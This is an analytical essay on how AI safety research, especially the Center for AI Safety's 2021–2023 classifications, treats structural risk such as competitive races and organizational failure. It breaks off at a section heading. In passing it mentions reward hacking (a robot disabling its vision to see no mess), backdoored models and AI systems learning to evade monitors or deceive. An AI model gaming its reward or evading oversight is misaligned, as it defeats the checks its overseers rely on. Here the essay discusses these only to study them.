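# Systemic safety, AI races and organizational risk in the Center for AI Safety's classifications of AI risk

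## What is structural risk, and how did safety researchers treat it before 2021?

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from the incentives and relations among the people, companies and states that build and use AI, even when no one intends harm and no system malfunctions. For example, if a company cuts its safety tests short because a rival is about to launch, the danger to the public increases even if the software works as designed.

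Technical safety research, meaning machine-learning (ML) research that aims to make AI systems safer, has mostly studied single AI models and their behaviour. Two widely read classifications of risk also include other hazards. The first, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), lists research problems under four headings. The fourth is "systemic safety", the use of ML to reduce hazards in the setting where people handle AI systems. The second, published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, names four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, AI races, organizational risk and rogue AIs. Both drew on ideas that a few researchers had worked out between 2018 and 2020.

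### Accidents, misuse and structure

Discussions of structural risk usually start from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay for the website Lawfare by Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, then director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They noticed that analysts tended to sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people who use AI unethically, such as a fraudster who fakes a voice or a video to trick someone into handing over a password. Accidents cover systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a third, structural perspective to these two.

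In early 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

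People looking for a culprit or a fault tend to stop at the last step before the harm, where a person abused the tool or a component failed, so their remedies are to punish the person or fix the component. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead ask how much the risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. Stopping a fraudster prevents that fraud, but replacing one engineer at Uber would leave the successor facing the same chief executive and the same competitors. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

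Existing pressures shape how people build and deploy AI, as at Uber, but AI can also change those pressures. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could still retaliate after a first strike, and some analysts worry that AI will make it easier to track an enemy's missiles and submarines. A state that fears for its arsenal has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI-controlled weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to the European railways of 1914. The trains ran as intended, but on one prominent reading, their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize.

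These examples are not equally strong evidence. The essay notes that historians still disagree about the railways, and it leaves open how plausible the nuclear scenario is. The Uber crash, a well-documented case in which one person died, is the strongest example but by far the smallest. In 2019, the argument that structure matters for AI therefore rested on that crash, plus analogies and scenarios.

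The three kinds of risk also overlap more than their names suggest. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner "accidents" and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounded to him as if no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same crashes, which killed 346 people, to illustrate competitive pressure. Both descriptions fit, because Boeing took shortcuts to keep pace with competitors. A structural explanation adds an earlier cause and need not excuse anybody, so it seems better to look for malice, error and incentives in every case than to assign each case to only one of them.

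### Collective action problems

Many structural risks are collective action problems, in which choices that are rational for each actor leave all of them worse off. For example, two carmakers might each be deciding whether to keep a cautious emergency brake that makes test rides jerky. Using made-up values for the outcomes, each gets 3 if both keep the brake. If only one switches it off, that firm gets 4 for its smoother demonstrations and the other gets 1. If both switch it off, neither has an advantage, both face more crashes, and each gets 2. Whatever the other firm does, a firm gets one point more by switching the brake off. Both therefore do so and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

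Good intentions and good engineering do little here, because a firm that keeps its brake when its rival does not will lose. A rule that binds both firms does help. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that legislatures, agencies and courts can impose one within a country through regulation and legal liability, though regulators often lack the money and competence. There is no such authority over countries, so states would need to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, then find ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. The essay cites past agreements, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, as grounds for hope.

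In some structural cases, fear motivates the actors more than gain does. The state that escalates early might gladly hold back if it were sure its rival would too, so reassurance can help. Reassurance is useless in the carmakers' case, because each firm would switch off the brake even if it were certain that the other would leave its own on.

### What technical safety researchers studied

Technical researchers at the time rarely addressed questions like these. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), for example, focused instead on accidents. Its six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined these as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective function (the formula a system learns to maximize), take too little care over the learning process, or make other errors in implementing machine learning.

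Their running example is a robot that cleans an office, and each of their five problems is a way for it to go wrong:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for an office free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot answer a question about every object, so the robot must work out from limited feedback that it may throw away a candy wrapper and must set aside a stray phone.
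- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two come from a wrong objective. In the third, the designer has the right objective but lacks the resources to check it often. The last two come from how and where the robot learned.

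To limit a robot's side effects, a designer might penalize it by the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀) between the present state of its environment, *sᵢ*, and an initial state, *s*₀, but the robot would then resist every change, including changes that other people make. To try to isolate the robot's own effects, the designer could instead compare the future state under the robot's actual policy with the one that would follow if it acted very passively, for instance by standing still. This is a better penalty, though "passive" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage. Amodei and colleagues remark that the real aim is to avoid negative externalities, the economist's term for costs that fall on others. An economist would probably then consider a tax or a rule for all firms, whereas the paper's remedies change what one agent maximizes or how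 it learns.

None of the five problems covers the disabled brake at Uber. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim in time, and the failure lay in a decision people made under pressure. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on economics and policy, among other fields, but they set it aside for problems that were ready for experiments. They had reason to do so, because a researcher can build a simulated office and count broken vases, but there was no comparable way to test market pressure.

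### Organizations and many stakeholders

Two works from before 2021 brought structural factors into technical research, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite both. The earlier is *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), a short note by Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University. Dietterich reasons that a human organization deploys every AI system, so the organization and the system must be reliable as a unit.

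Dietterich took the standard of reliability from an older dispute. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are normal and unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Partly in reply, other scholars studied how organizations that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electrical grids avoid disaster. They called these high-reliability organizations and found that they share five traits. The organizations are preoccupied with failure, so they study near misses and take a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They resist simple interpretations and keep people with different expertise around to dispute them. A small group always watches operations closely. Teams practise improvising responses to surprise. Authority is loose enough that anyone can raise an alarm and halt the work.

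Dietterich drew three lessons for AI. The first was to build these traits into the combined team of humans and machines, for example with systems that monitor themselves and their operators for anomalies. The second was to keep AI out of places where the surrounding organization cannot become reliable. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91.3% of the total. A police force could cope with that error rate if staff checked every alarm, but an officer using face recognition on a body camera could not when facing someone who may be armed. The third was that AI systems should monitor the organization itself for problems such as complacency and hubris, and have the power to stop operations.

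The note contains no experiments, and Dietterich admits that he does not know the Welsh force's actual procedures. He also does not discuss how to get a company to accept a machine that can halt its operations, though a company under pressure from rivals has strong reason to refuse one.

Pressure among rivals does appear in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a long report on how technical research might reduce the risk of human extinction. Andrew Critch and David Krueger describe people's use of AI as delegation and classify it by the number of human stakeholders and AI systems. In single/single delegation, one stakeholder relies on one system, as with the cleaning robot. Multi/single delegation has several stakeholders and one system, single/multi has one stakeholder and several systems, and multi/multi has several of each. Critch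 and Krueger wrote that most technical work that people cited as relevant to catastrophic risk had concentrated on single/single delegation.

They thought this focus could mislead because of what they call the multiplicity thesis. Suppose someone learns how to delegate effectively to one powerful system. Outsiders will want a share of control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also profit by selling copies, and other laboratories will try to replicate its capabilities. Soon there are many stakeholders and many systems, and methods designed for one stakeholder and one system may no longer work.

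Critch and Krueger give both sides of the debate over whether researchers must prepare for this in advance. An optimist can argue that people will coordinate by ordinary political means, as states did when they signed the Montreal Protocol 14 years after scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer. A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden market collapse produced by interactions among competing firms' trading algorithms. Critch and Krueger do not try to settle the debate, but they argue that technical preparation is wise either way, because it has to come before the unstable conditions that would call for it.

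Of the 29 directions in Critch and Krueger's research agenda, 12 concern single/single delegation and the other 17 involve several humans, several systems or both. They list "unsafe development races" among the social conditions that could lead to a fatal deployment. Their scheme handles organizations less well, because it counts an institution as a single human stakeholder if it is well enough organized and internally aligned. They call it an open question when that simplification is justified. An analysis that uses it leaves out the internal pressures that helped cause the Uber crash.

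Hendrycks and colleagues mention both works only briefly. They cite Dietterich in their section on monitoring to say that high-reliability organizations are relatively successful at avoiding catastrophes, and they give Critch and Krueger one sentence in a review of related agendas. Their 2021 paper is more closely tied to *Concrete Problems*. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers, and the 2021 paper presents its list as a revision and expansion of the earlier one, with risks around deployment among the additions.

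### The Center for AI Safety and the question of influence

The 2021 problem list predates CAIS, which Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022. When the list appeared in September 2021, Hendrycks and Steinhardt were at the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini was at Google and Schulman was at OpenAI. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,160,000 to CAIS, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). CAIS's *About us* page gives its mission as reducing societal-scale risks from AI through research, advocacy and "field-building", which means recruiting, training and equipping researchers.

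CAIS has since presented the list as part of its own work, under "Conceptual Research" on its *AI Safety Research* page, with the original date. The same page includes papers by Hendrycks, its director, from as early as 2016, so CAIS seems to count his earlier papers as part of its work too.

CAIS had ways to reach technical researchers besides its papers. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) reports that by November 2023 about 200 people were using the center's free computing cluster for 63 safety projects, and that its online course had brought roughly 100 students, researchers and engineers into the field. An organization with those means might plausibly keep structural questions in front of people whose training and tools lead them to focus on single models, but it would take evidence to establish whether CAIS's categories did so.

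Technical papers from outside CAIS that work on the listed problems and cite the list as a reason would be evidence in favour. So would experiments on several competing actors or on a whole organization, and policy proposals from CAIS that change the incentives between companies or the management inside them. Papers that cite the list in their opening paragraph and then test one model would be evidence against, as would structural research that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe or on Critch and Krueger and does not draw on CAIS's work.

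The evidence is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a program that finds and patches insecure code belongs under systemic safety but doesn't change any company's incentives, so rapid growth in such programs would be a success for the category but little evidence of structural thinking. Second, structural ideas were already circulating among technical researchers by 2020, so their persistence afterwards does not show that the categories sustained them. More direct evidence would be a statement from a researcher, a funder or a course description that the category was the reason for taking up a structural problem.

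## What did the 2021 problem list mean by "systemic safety"?

Hendrycks and colleagues sorted 12 research problems under four headings:

- Robustness (two problems): systems should keep working in rare situations and under attack, so that a car still recognizes a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden.
- Monitoring (three): operators should be able to spot trouble, such as a "backdoor" in a face-recognition lock that lets in an intruder who wears a certain pair of glasses.
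- Alignment (five): systems should have objectives that reflect human values and pursue them safely, unlike the game-playing agent that scored highly in a boat race by going the wrong way and ramming other boats.
- Systemic safety (two): researchers should apply ML to cybersecurity and to better-informed decision-making.

An appendix relates the headings to one another by treating risk as the product of how common a hazard is, how exposed people are to it, and how much harm it does. On a wet floor, a warning sign reduces exposure, which corresponds to monitoring. Young adults are less vulnerable to a fall than elderly people, which corresponds to robustness. A fan that dries the floor reduces the hazard, which corresponds to systemic safety. The analogy captures what was new about the category, because the fan changes the building rather than the person walking through it. But if the floor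 were wet every morning because a manager had halved the cleaning staff, a structural analysis would start with the manager's decision.

### Machine learning for cyberdefence

ML systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in that software may be able to take over an autonomous system even if its model has no flaws. Attackers can also steal models, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought some models might be unsuitable for wide distribution and would need secure computers. In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, Hendrycks wrote that the spread of powerful models might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons.

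Theft also matters for structural risk. Critch and Krueger expected powerful systems to spread, and theft makes that happen sooner. Good security would therefore limit the number of competitors for a while, though it wouldn't affect how hard the existing ones compete.

ML may also change the attacks themselves. Hacking took specialized skill in 2021, but a model fine-tuned for it (trained further on that task) could sharply reduce the skill needed. Attacks could become faster, stealthier and more numerous. Some past attacks had already damaged power grids and other physical infrastructure. Defenders normally try to make an attack cost more than it is worth, but that stops working if attackers have many options that cost almost nothing.

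Hendrycks and colleagues called the severity of this risk speculative, but they pointed out that neural networks were quickly learning to write code while very few people were applying deep learning to security. In their rough ratings of all 12 problems, only ML for cybersecurity got top marks for both neglect and tractability, meaning that leading conferences published few papers on it and that a large effort would find easy gains. They gave it the middle mark for importance.

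The 2021 problem list describes several ways models could help defend computer systems. A model could monitor a network for intruders and impersonators, or detect when a program sends data that it should not. It could search code for vulnerabilities and feed programs unexpected inputs to see whether they break. It could also predict the next phase of an attack in progress. Researchers could score its warnings by how early they come, how many are correct, how many real attacks they catch, and how well they explain the danger. Later models might also write security patches.

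Some of these tools would also help attackers, so "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" recommends techniques that are clearly defensive. This rule is easy to apply to a program that writes patches. Vulnerability detection, which the paper also suggests, is much harder to classify because attackers and defenders can use the same findings.

### Forecasts and advice for decision-makers

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cold War to argue for better decision-making. They describe nuclear weapons as "a reliable and dependable technology", yet misunderstanding and political turbulence brought humanity to the brink of catastrophe several times. On their account, the danger came from the people and institutions in charge of the weapons. Reliable ML systems would likewise fail to keep people safe if the institutions that steer them made bad decisions. The most pivotal decisions come during crises, and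 they expected future crises to be similarly risky as states made weapons out of ML.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the same kind of argument about the railways of 1914, where the technology also worked but the outcome was terrible. The Cold War fits the argument slightly less well, because the technology did not always work. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the judgement of the officer on duty made up for the failure. This weakens the premise that the machinery was reliable, but it supports the conclusion that safety depended on how people handled it.

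The first remedy is forecasting. Political leaders and military commanders already rely on human forecasters, who assign probabilities to events in the coming months or years, such as a border clash or an epidemic. Forecasters' scores depend partly on calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Forecasting is hard because the relevant information is scattered across many varied sources. An ML system could take in more of it, work faster, weigh several perspectives and avoid partisanship. Researchers could test such a system by giving it only data from before a pivotal historical event and checking whether it predicts the event.

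The second remedy is an advisory system that identifies questions nobody has asked. A forecast can refine the estimate of a known risk, whereas an advisory system might uncover a new one. It could show a government similar past situations and how often they ended badly. Later versions might also identify who has a stake in a decision, suggest alternatives and point out trade-offs. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed both kinds of tool in the hope that they would correct misperceptions and so make rash decisions and accidental escalation less likely.

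If these tools worked, they would help most when actors are driven by fear. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to strike might hold back if a trusted forecast put the chance at one in a thousand. But a better forecast would not help the two carmakers with the cautious emergency brake, because neither has misjudged the other.

Good information could also make a crisis worse. A government might strike first because of an accurate forecast that put the chance of attack at 30%. The paper warns that users may rely too much on a forecasting tool, or take more risks because they have one, but it doesn't discuss what happens when one side has the tool and the other side knows it.

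### From "external" to "systemic"

The category was originally called "External Safety". Hendrycks and colleagues posted five versions of the paper between September 2021 and June 2022. The version of 25 December 2021 still had a section with that name, but the version of 16 June 2022 called it "Systemic Safety". The name changed either in the June version or in the only version between them, posted on 29 April 2022. The public revision history gives no reason for the change.

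The one-line definition also changed slightly. The aim was first to use ML to address "risks" to how people handle ML systems, and later to address "broader risks", though a caption under the old name already mentions "broader contextual risks". The Cold War argument stayed the same. In the older text, the close calls show that "external safety issues" can make technologies unsafe. Hendrycks's May 2023 summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has a nearly identical sentence with "systemic issues" instead.

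"External" means only that the hazard lies outside the model. "Systemic" suggests that the hazard comes from how the parts of a system affect one another, as when economists call a banking crisis systemic because trouble spreads from bank to bank. The abstract on the paper's listing page strengthens that impression by setting "inherent model hazards" beside "systemic hazards". The problems worked through in the paper were still cyberdefence and decision aids, although someone who first saw the category under its new name could reasonably expect it to cover races between companies.

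### Competition in the diagnosis but not in the agenda

In their introduction, Hendrycks and colleagues name competitive pressure as a source of hazard, citing the 737 MAX, which Boeing rushed to market by making unsafe design choices and pressuring inspectors. But none of the 12 problems is about competition. A problem about competition might have been to simulate several developers who each choose how long to test a product before release, and to measure whether a disclosure or liability rule changes their choices.

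The section on alignment has a similar gap. It opens with companies that have cut corners on safety, invaded users' privacy and lied to customers about cigarettes, and it attributes some of this to the pursuit of shareholder value. It then says that technical problems would remain even if society solved these. One is value learning, or teaching systems to estimate things like human wellbeing, so that companies and policymakers can give their systems better goals. That would help a company that wants to serve its users but doesn't know how to measure whether it does. A company that earns more from keeping people online than from making them happy would have little financial reason to adopt those better goals.

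Elsewhere the paper uses corporate misconduct as an analogy for what a model might do. It cites Volkswagen, which built cars that could cheat emissions tests, to make it plausible that an AI system might learn to evade its monitors. An appendix adapts a risk management framework from the US Department of Defense. It replaces the department's category for personnel management with one for ML systems, but keeps a category for an organization's ability to operate a system safely.

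The paper acknowledges these limits, calling policy and governance work integral to safe deployment and saying that technical solutions to social problems have limits. It concentrates on experimental ML because "we expect most readers are technical ML researchers". It also suggests, in a sentence each, adding tools to help regulators audit AI systems and ML that helps people cooperate as possible extensions of the category. Either would have addressed the carmakers' problem more directly than anything on the list. A rule that binds both firms needs someone who can check that they obey it, and auditing tools could make checking easier. On cooperation, the paper cites a research agenda led by Allan Dafoe, who had co-written the 2019 essay on structural risk.

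### How Hendrycks presented the list

Hendrycks himself wrote much of the early commentary on the list. His preview for Berkeley's AI research blog, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), which AIhub reposted on 26 October, covered robustness, monitoring and alignment. The AIhub copy doesn't name the fourth category and says only that the full paper describes "several more problems". Another copy adds a sentence saying that the paper also considers External Safety. A researcher who read only the preview would have thought the list was about problems with models.

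The paper reached people already working on alignment through issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, which the newsletter's podcast released as a recording on 20 October 2021. The issue listed the paper among its highlights, which suggests that the editor thought it important. But the newsletter credits the summary to Hendrycks, who also wrote the long opinion that follows it. Both texts are therefore good evidence of what he hoped the list would do, but not of what anyone else thought of it.

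In that opinion, Hendrycks said he wanted more than a third of ML researchers to work on safety. He did not expect philosophical arguments about alignment to achieve this, so he planned to attract people with interesting problems and make safety work prestigious. The paper therefore avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities) and mostly leaves the danger of human extinction implicit, using phrases such as "permanent catastrophe". In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

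This explains much of the paper's tone, but I doubt it explains why the problem is missing. The paper had already raised competition between aircraft makers, an ordinary subject that would not have put off any academic. A better explanation is that the list was for people who train models and measure the results, and a market is hard to train or measure. That explanation is still incomplete, because the work on cooperation that the paper cites was partly ML research, with experiments on several learning agents at once.

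Hendrycks told readers of the Alignment Newsletter that External Safety was technical research for reducing "Governance" risks, and that people who worried mainly about global turbulence would find technical work to do there. He also reported that experts who commented on drafts often gave opposite advice, with some considering certain alignment problems unimportant and others considering the same ones critical. He mentioned no such disagreement over External Safety, which could mean that the reviewers agreed with it or that they had little interest in it.

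### Structure in a technical agenda, or structure as a task for models?

A generous reading is that the category brought structural concerns into a technical agenda. *Concrete Problems*, the list that this one revised, had no comparable category. The 2021 paper told ML researchers that a well-behaved model can be dangerous in the wrong hands or in a tense enough world, and that their skills were relevant to these dangers. Its table of which problems reduce which risks marks both systemic-safety problems, but only three of the other ten, as reducing "institutional and societal risks". The appendix also proposes a strategy for the whole field, with shared standards, incentives to follow them, and alliances among universities, companies and governments. These remedies are structural, but the paper does not include them among its research problems.

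A more critical reading is that the category turned structural problems into modeling tasks. Researchers would respond to poor institutional decisions by training a forecaster, and to attackers gaining an advantage by training a detector. In both cases they would build a model and score it on a benchmark, as ML researchers already do, without changing the incentives of the people around the model.

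The critical reading fits the worked problems better. If both research programs had succeeded completely before 2018, Uber's engineers would still have switched off the emergency brake, because they did it on purpose and under pressure from above. Boeing's managers might have received a more accurate estimate of the chance of a crash, which could have mattered, but they would have had the same competitor and the same reasons to hurry the inspectors. The generous reading is right about the paper's motivation, and it would have a much stronger case if the paper had treated auditing and cooperation as full problems with their own research directions.

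Hendrycks could have added them in his May 2023 summary, when he was already directing CAIS. He opened the summary with Boeing's pressure on inspectors, and under systemic safety he again listed ML for cybersecurity and ML for informed decision-making.

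## How did the 2022 papers widen the idea from tools to whole systems?

In 2022, between the list and his summary of it, Hendrycks wrote at much greater length about management, incentives and competition. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide to help ML researchers judge whether their work reduces existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that permanently curtails humanity's potential. It supplements "Pragmatic AI Safety", a series of forum posts that Hendrycks wrote with Thomas Woodside, also in 2022. Both works borrow ideas from engineers who study accidents in dangerous industries, and both treat an AI model as one part of a larger system that includes its operators, their managers and their competitors.

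### Hazards and the risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. An inherent hazard belongs to the system itself, like the hazardous materials in a chemical plant. A systemic hazard comes from the "broader sociotechnical system or social factors such as safety culture and management", where "sociotechnical" means that people and technology are considered together. The 2021 problem list had defined systemic safety as applying ML to certain problems. The new definition is based on where the danger comes from, so a company whose managers ignore warnings is a systemic hazard whether or not ML could help.

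The guide then gives the equation behind the wet-floor analogy of 2021:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here covers both how severe and how common the danger is. To reduce the risk from a chemical leak, a company can lower the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, lower exposure by building its plant far from any town, and lower vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing.

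As in the 2021 analogy, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability. Alignment reduces the hazard that the model itself poses. Systemic safety was the fan in that analogy and reduced only the hazard, but it is now meant to reduce hazard, exposure and vulnerability where the risk comes from the wider system.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's AI model proposes a dangerous drug dose 100 times a year. A monitoring program stops half the proposals, and the controller on the drug pump wrongly accepts one in ten of the rest. Patients then receive 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 dangerous doses a year. A better model, a better monitor or a stricter controller could each halve that number. But suppose the managers save money by putting off the pump's software updates and letting the night shift mute the monitor. If 80% of the dangerous proposals now get past the monitor and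 the controller accepts one in five of those, patients receive 16 dangerous doses a year from the same model.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and say that the multiplication sign merely indicates that the terms interact. The hospital example shows why the equation shouldn't be read literally. In a literal product, an analyst could change one term and hold the others fixed, but the managers' one decision changed two terms at once. Improving one term can also worsen another, since nurses who trust a good monitor may stop checking doses themselves. The hospital could at least count doses, but the severity of an arms race has no obvious unit.

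*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a looser formula. Its factors include a system's cognitive capabilities, autonomy, access to resources and delegated authority, along with the institutions and controls around it. Unlike a true product, which is zero if any factor is zero, the formula allows for risk even when a factor is absent. Increasing a factor also does not necessarily increase the risk.

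An extended version of the 2022 equation divides the product by people's ability to cope with an accident. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, that ability might be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk would be limitless. Their conclusion depends on defining an existential catastrophe as permanent, since a notional formula can't establish it.

### Against the single root cause

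Much of the guide's account of accidents comes from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who wrote *Engineering a Safer World*. Investigators traditionally start from a failure and work backwards along a chain of events until they reach a "root cause". Hendrycks and Mazeika, following Leveson, object that a chain can't represent feedback loops or causes that act together or at a distance.

For example, a company might launch a product after little testing and have no accident. Its managers take this as a sign that they tested too much and cut the tests again. Competitors notice the faster launches and cut their own tests, which pushes the first company to go faster still. When an accident eventually happens, an investigator could call any of these decisions the root cause, but the danger came from the way they reinforced each other. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore prefer to ask how various factors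 contributed. They call safety an "emergent property" of the whole system, which can't be found in any one part, just as a traffic jam can't be found in any one car.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already urged people to look past the last step before the harm. The guide adds a list of places to look, which it calls diffuse or contributing factors:

- Safety culture: the attitudes and beliefs of a system's creators towards safety. Leveson considers this the most important factor to fix.
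- Team resources: whether a safety team exists, how many people it has, and how much computing power and money for data it gets.
- Incentives: whether a field rewards people for improving safety when capabilities stay the same.
- Leadership: how aware and prudent the leaders are, and how well the organization reasons as a group.
- Pressure: whether deadlines and competitors lead teams to cut corners or ignore troubling signs.
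- Rules and social pressure: these often arrive after a failure and encourage safer behaviour from then on.
- Upkeep: whether staff still inspect the system, and whether false alarms have taught them to ignore warnings.
- The cost of safety features: the cheaper they are, the more likely designers are to include them.

The last of these gives technical researchers a way to change an incentive. If an engineer invented an equally safe emergency brake that gave a smooth test ride, neither of the two carmakers would gain anything by switching it off, and no regulator would be needed to make them keep it on. This is probably the best argument for technical work on a structural problem. The argument is weaker where safety takes time, because a company that spends three more months on tests will launch three months later however good its engineers are.

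Hendrycks and Mazeika don't say how to measure most of these factors or how to weigh one against another. They are also a little too critical of the older method, root cause analysis. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, still includes it and describes it as investigating a risk for its "ultimate sources". An investigator can find several sources, so the criticism mainly applies to people who stop at one.

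In the guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika also want systems to gain "nines of reliability", which fits awkwardly with Leveson's approach. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If existential catastrophes struck at random at a constant rate, each extra nine would make one ten times less likely and give civilization ten times longer on average. But *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which also draws on Leveson, points out that reliability and safety are related but not the same. The brake on the Uber car was reliable in the sense that it stayed off after the engineers turned it off, but this did not make the car safe.

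### Three levels of risk

The guide also sorts risks by the level at which something goes wrong, adapting a scheme from the US Department of Defense that the 2021 problem list had used in an appendix.

| Level | What may fail | Examples from 2022 | Nearest category of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | One system's ability to operate safely | Anomalies, adversaries, unexpected new abilities | Rogue AIs |
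| Operational | An organization's ability to run a system safely | Alarm fatigue, model theft, poor safety culture, competitive pressure | Organizational risk |
| Institutional and societal | The ability of society and key institutions to act in an informed and prudent way | An AI arms race, incentives to create AI weapons | AI races |

The upper two levels roughly correspond to two of the four categories that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside later adopted in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which cites the guide. In 2022, competitive pressure on a company was an operational risk and an arms race between states was a societal one, but the 2023 overview puts both under AI races. The later categories are also based on what causes a failure (malice, competition, accident or the AI system itself) rather than on where it happens, as the levels were.

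The guide's discussion of eight "speculative hazards", which range from weaponization to deception by AI systems, contains an early form of the argument about races. Neither races nor organizational failures are on the list, but competition helps explain some of the hazards that are. Countries may find it hard not to build AI weapons if the most capable AI brings a strategic advantage. Organizations may voluntarily hand control to AI systems to keep up as the world speeds up, until people lack both the skills and the incentive to take it back. A year later, CAIS included this second worry in its account of AI races.

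Hendrycks and Mazeika match the hazards to technical research that could reduce them. They say policy could also help with weaponization, but leave policy outside the paper's scope.

### The X-Risk Sheet

An appendix turns the guide into a questionnaire of 15 questions, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own papers. The first eight cover how the work might make future AI systems safer, what disaster it could prevent, and whether the results are fragile or depend on human reliability. The next six cover whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and the last is for any other comments. Some questions need a written answer and others only a tick, and a tick usually counts against the work.

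Two of the questions bring in structural factors. In one, researchers identify the contributing factors their work affects "indirectly or diffusely", and the many examples given include audits, whistleblowers, incident reports and competition pressures. In the other, they say whether their approach trades off strongly against capabilities or economic value. If it does, Hendrycks and Mazeika take that as evidence that the approach won't be viable "without firm regulations to require it". It is useful to consider whether a safety technique would survive an AI race, but this question doesn't require researchers to consider whether anything could slow the race down.

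Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers as examples. One paper introduced a form of adversarial training, which makes a network more robust by attacking it while it learns. They ticked the box for competitive pressure because the method lowers ordinary accuracy and makes training much more expensive. They included safety culture under diffuse effects because the paper gave the field a metric. That may be fair for a community of researchers, but it is very different from what Leveson means by safety culture in an organization that runs dangerous machinery.

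At least six papers used the sheet or its questions between June 2022 and March 2024. Two of them were about institutions or society:

- *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) said that its work "builds towards improving institutional decision making and systemic safety". It argued that better decisions would make conflict less likely, and with it a rush to build AI weapons.
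- *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) argued that advanced AI will have to exist among nations, organizations and individuals, so researchers must first understand how these levels align or conflict.

The other four papers were about models. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) studied how a system can learn from people with different expertise. Its answer on diffuse effects was that the work would help people communicate accurate objectives to AI systems, which is a direct effect on a model. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looked for errors in systems that outperform people, and *Representation Engineering* (2023) tried to read and steer what happens inside a model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) measured dangerous knowledge in models and tested a way to remove it. In its answer to the sheet's question about how the work could make things worse,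 the paper conceded that the benchmark might serve as "a roadmap for malicious use".

So the sheet prompted at least one frank admission from researchers, but there is little sign that it changed what they studied. Hendrycks co-wrote the papers on forecasting, representation engineering and WMDP. Of the three papers from other groups, only the multi-level framework is structural, and it is a conceptual paper with no experiments. Some authors may also have had a financial reason to discuss existential risk. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the announcement of a workshop at a leading ML conference, offered $50,000 in awards for papers that adequately explained how their work related to existential risk.

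### Why indirect contributions count

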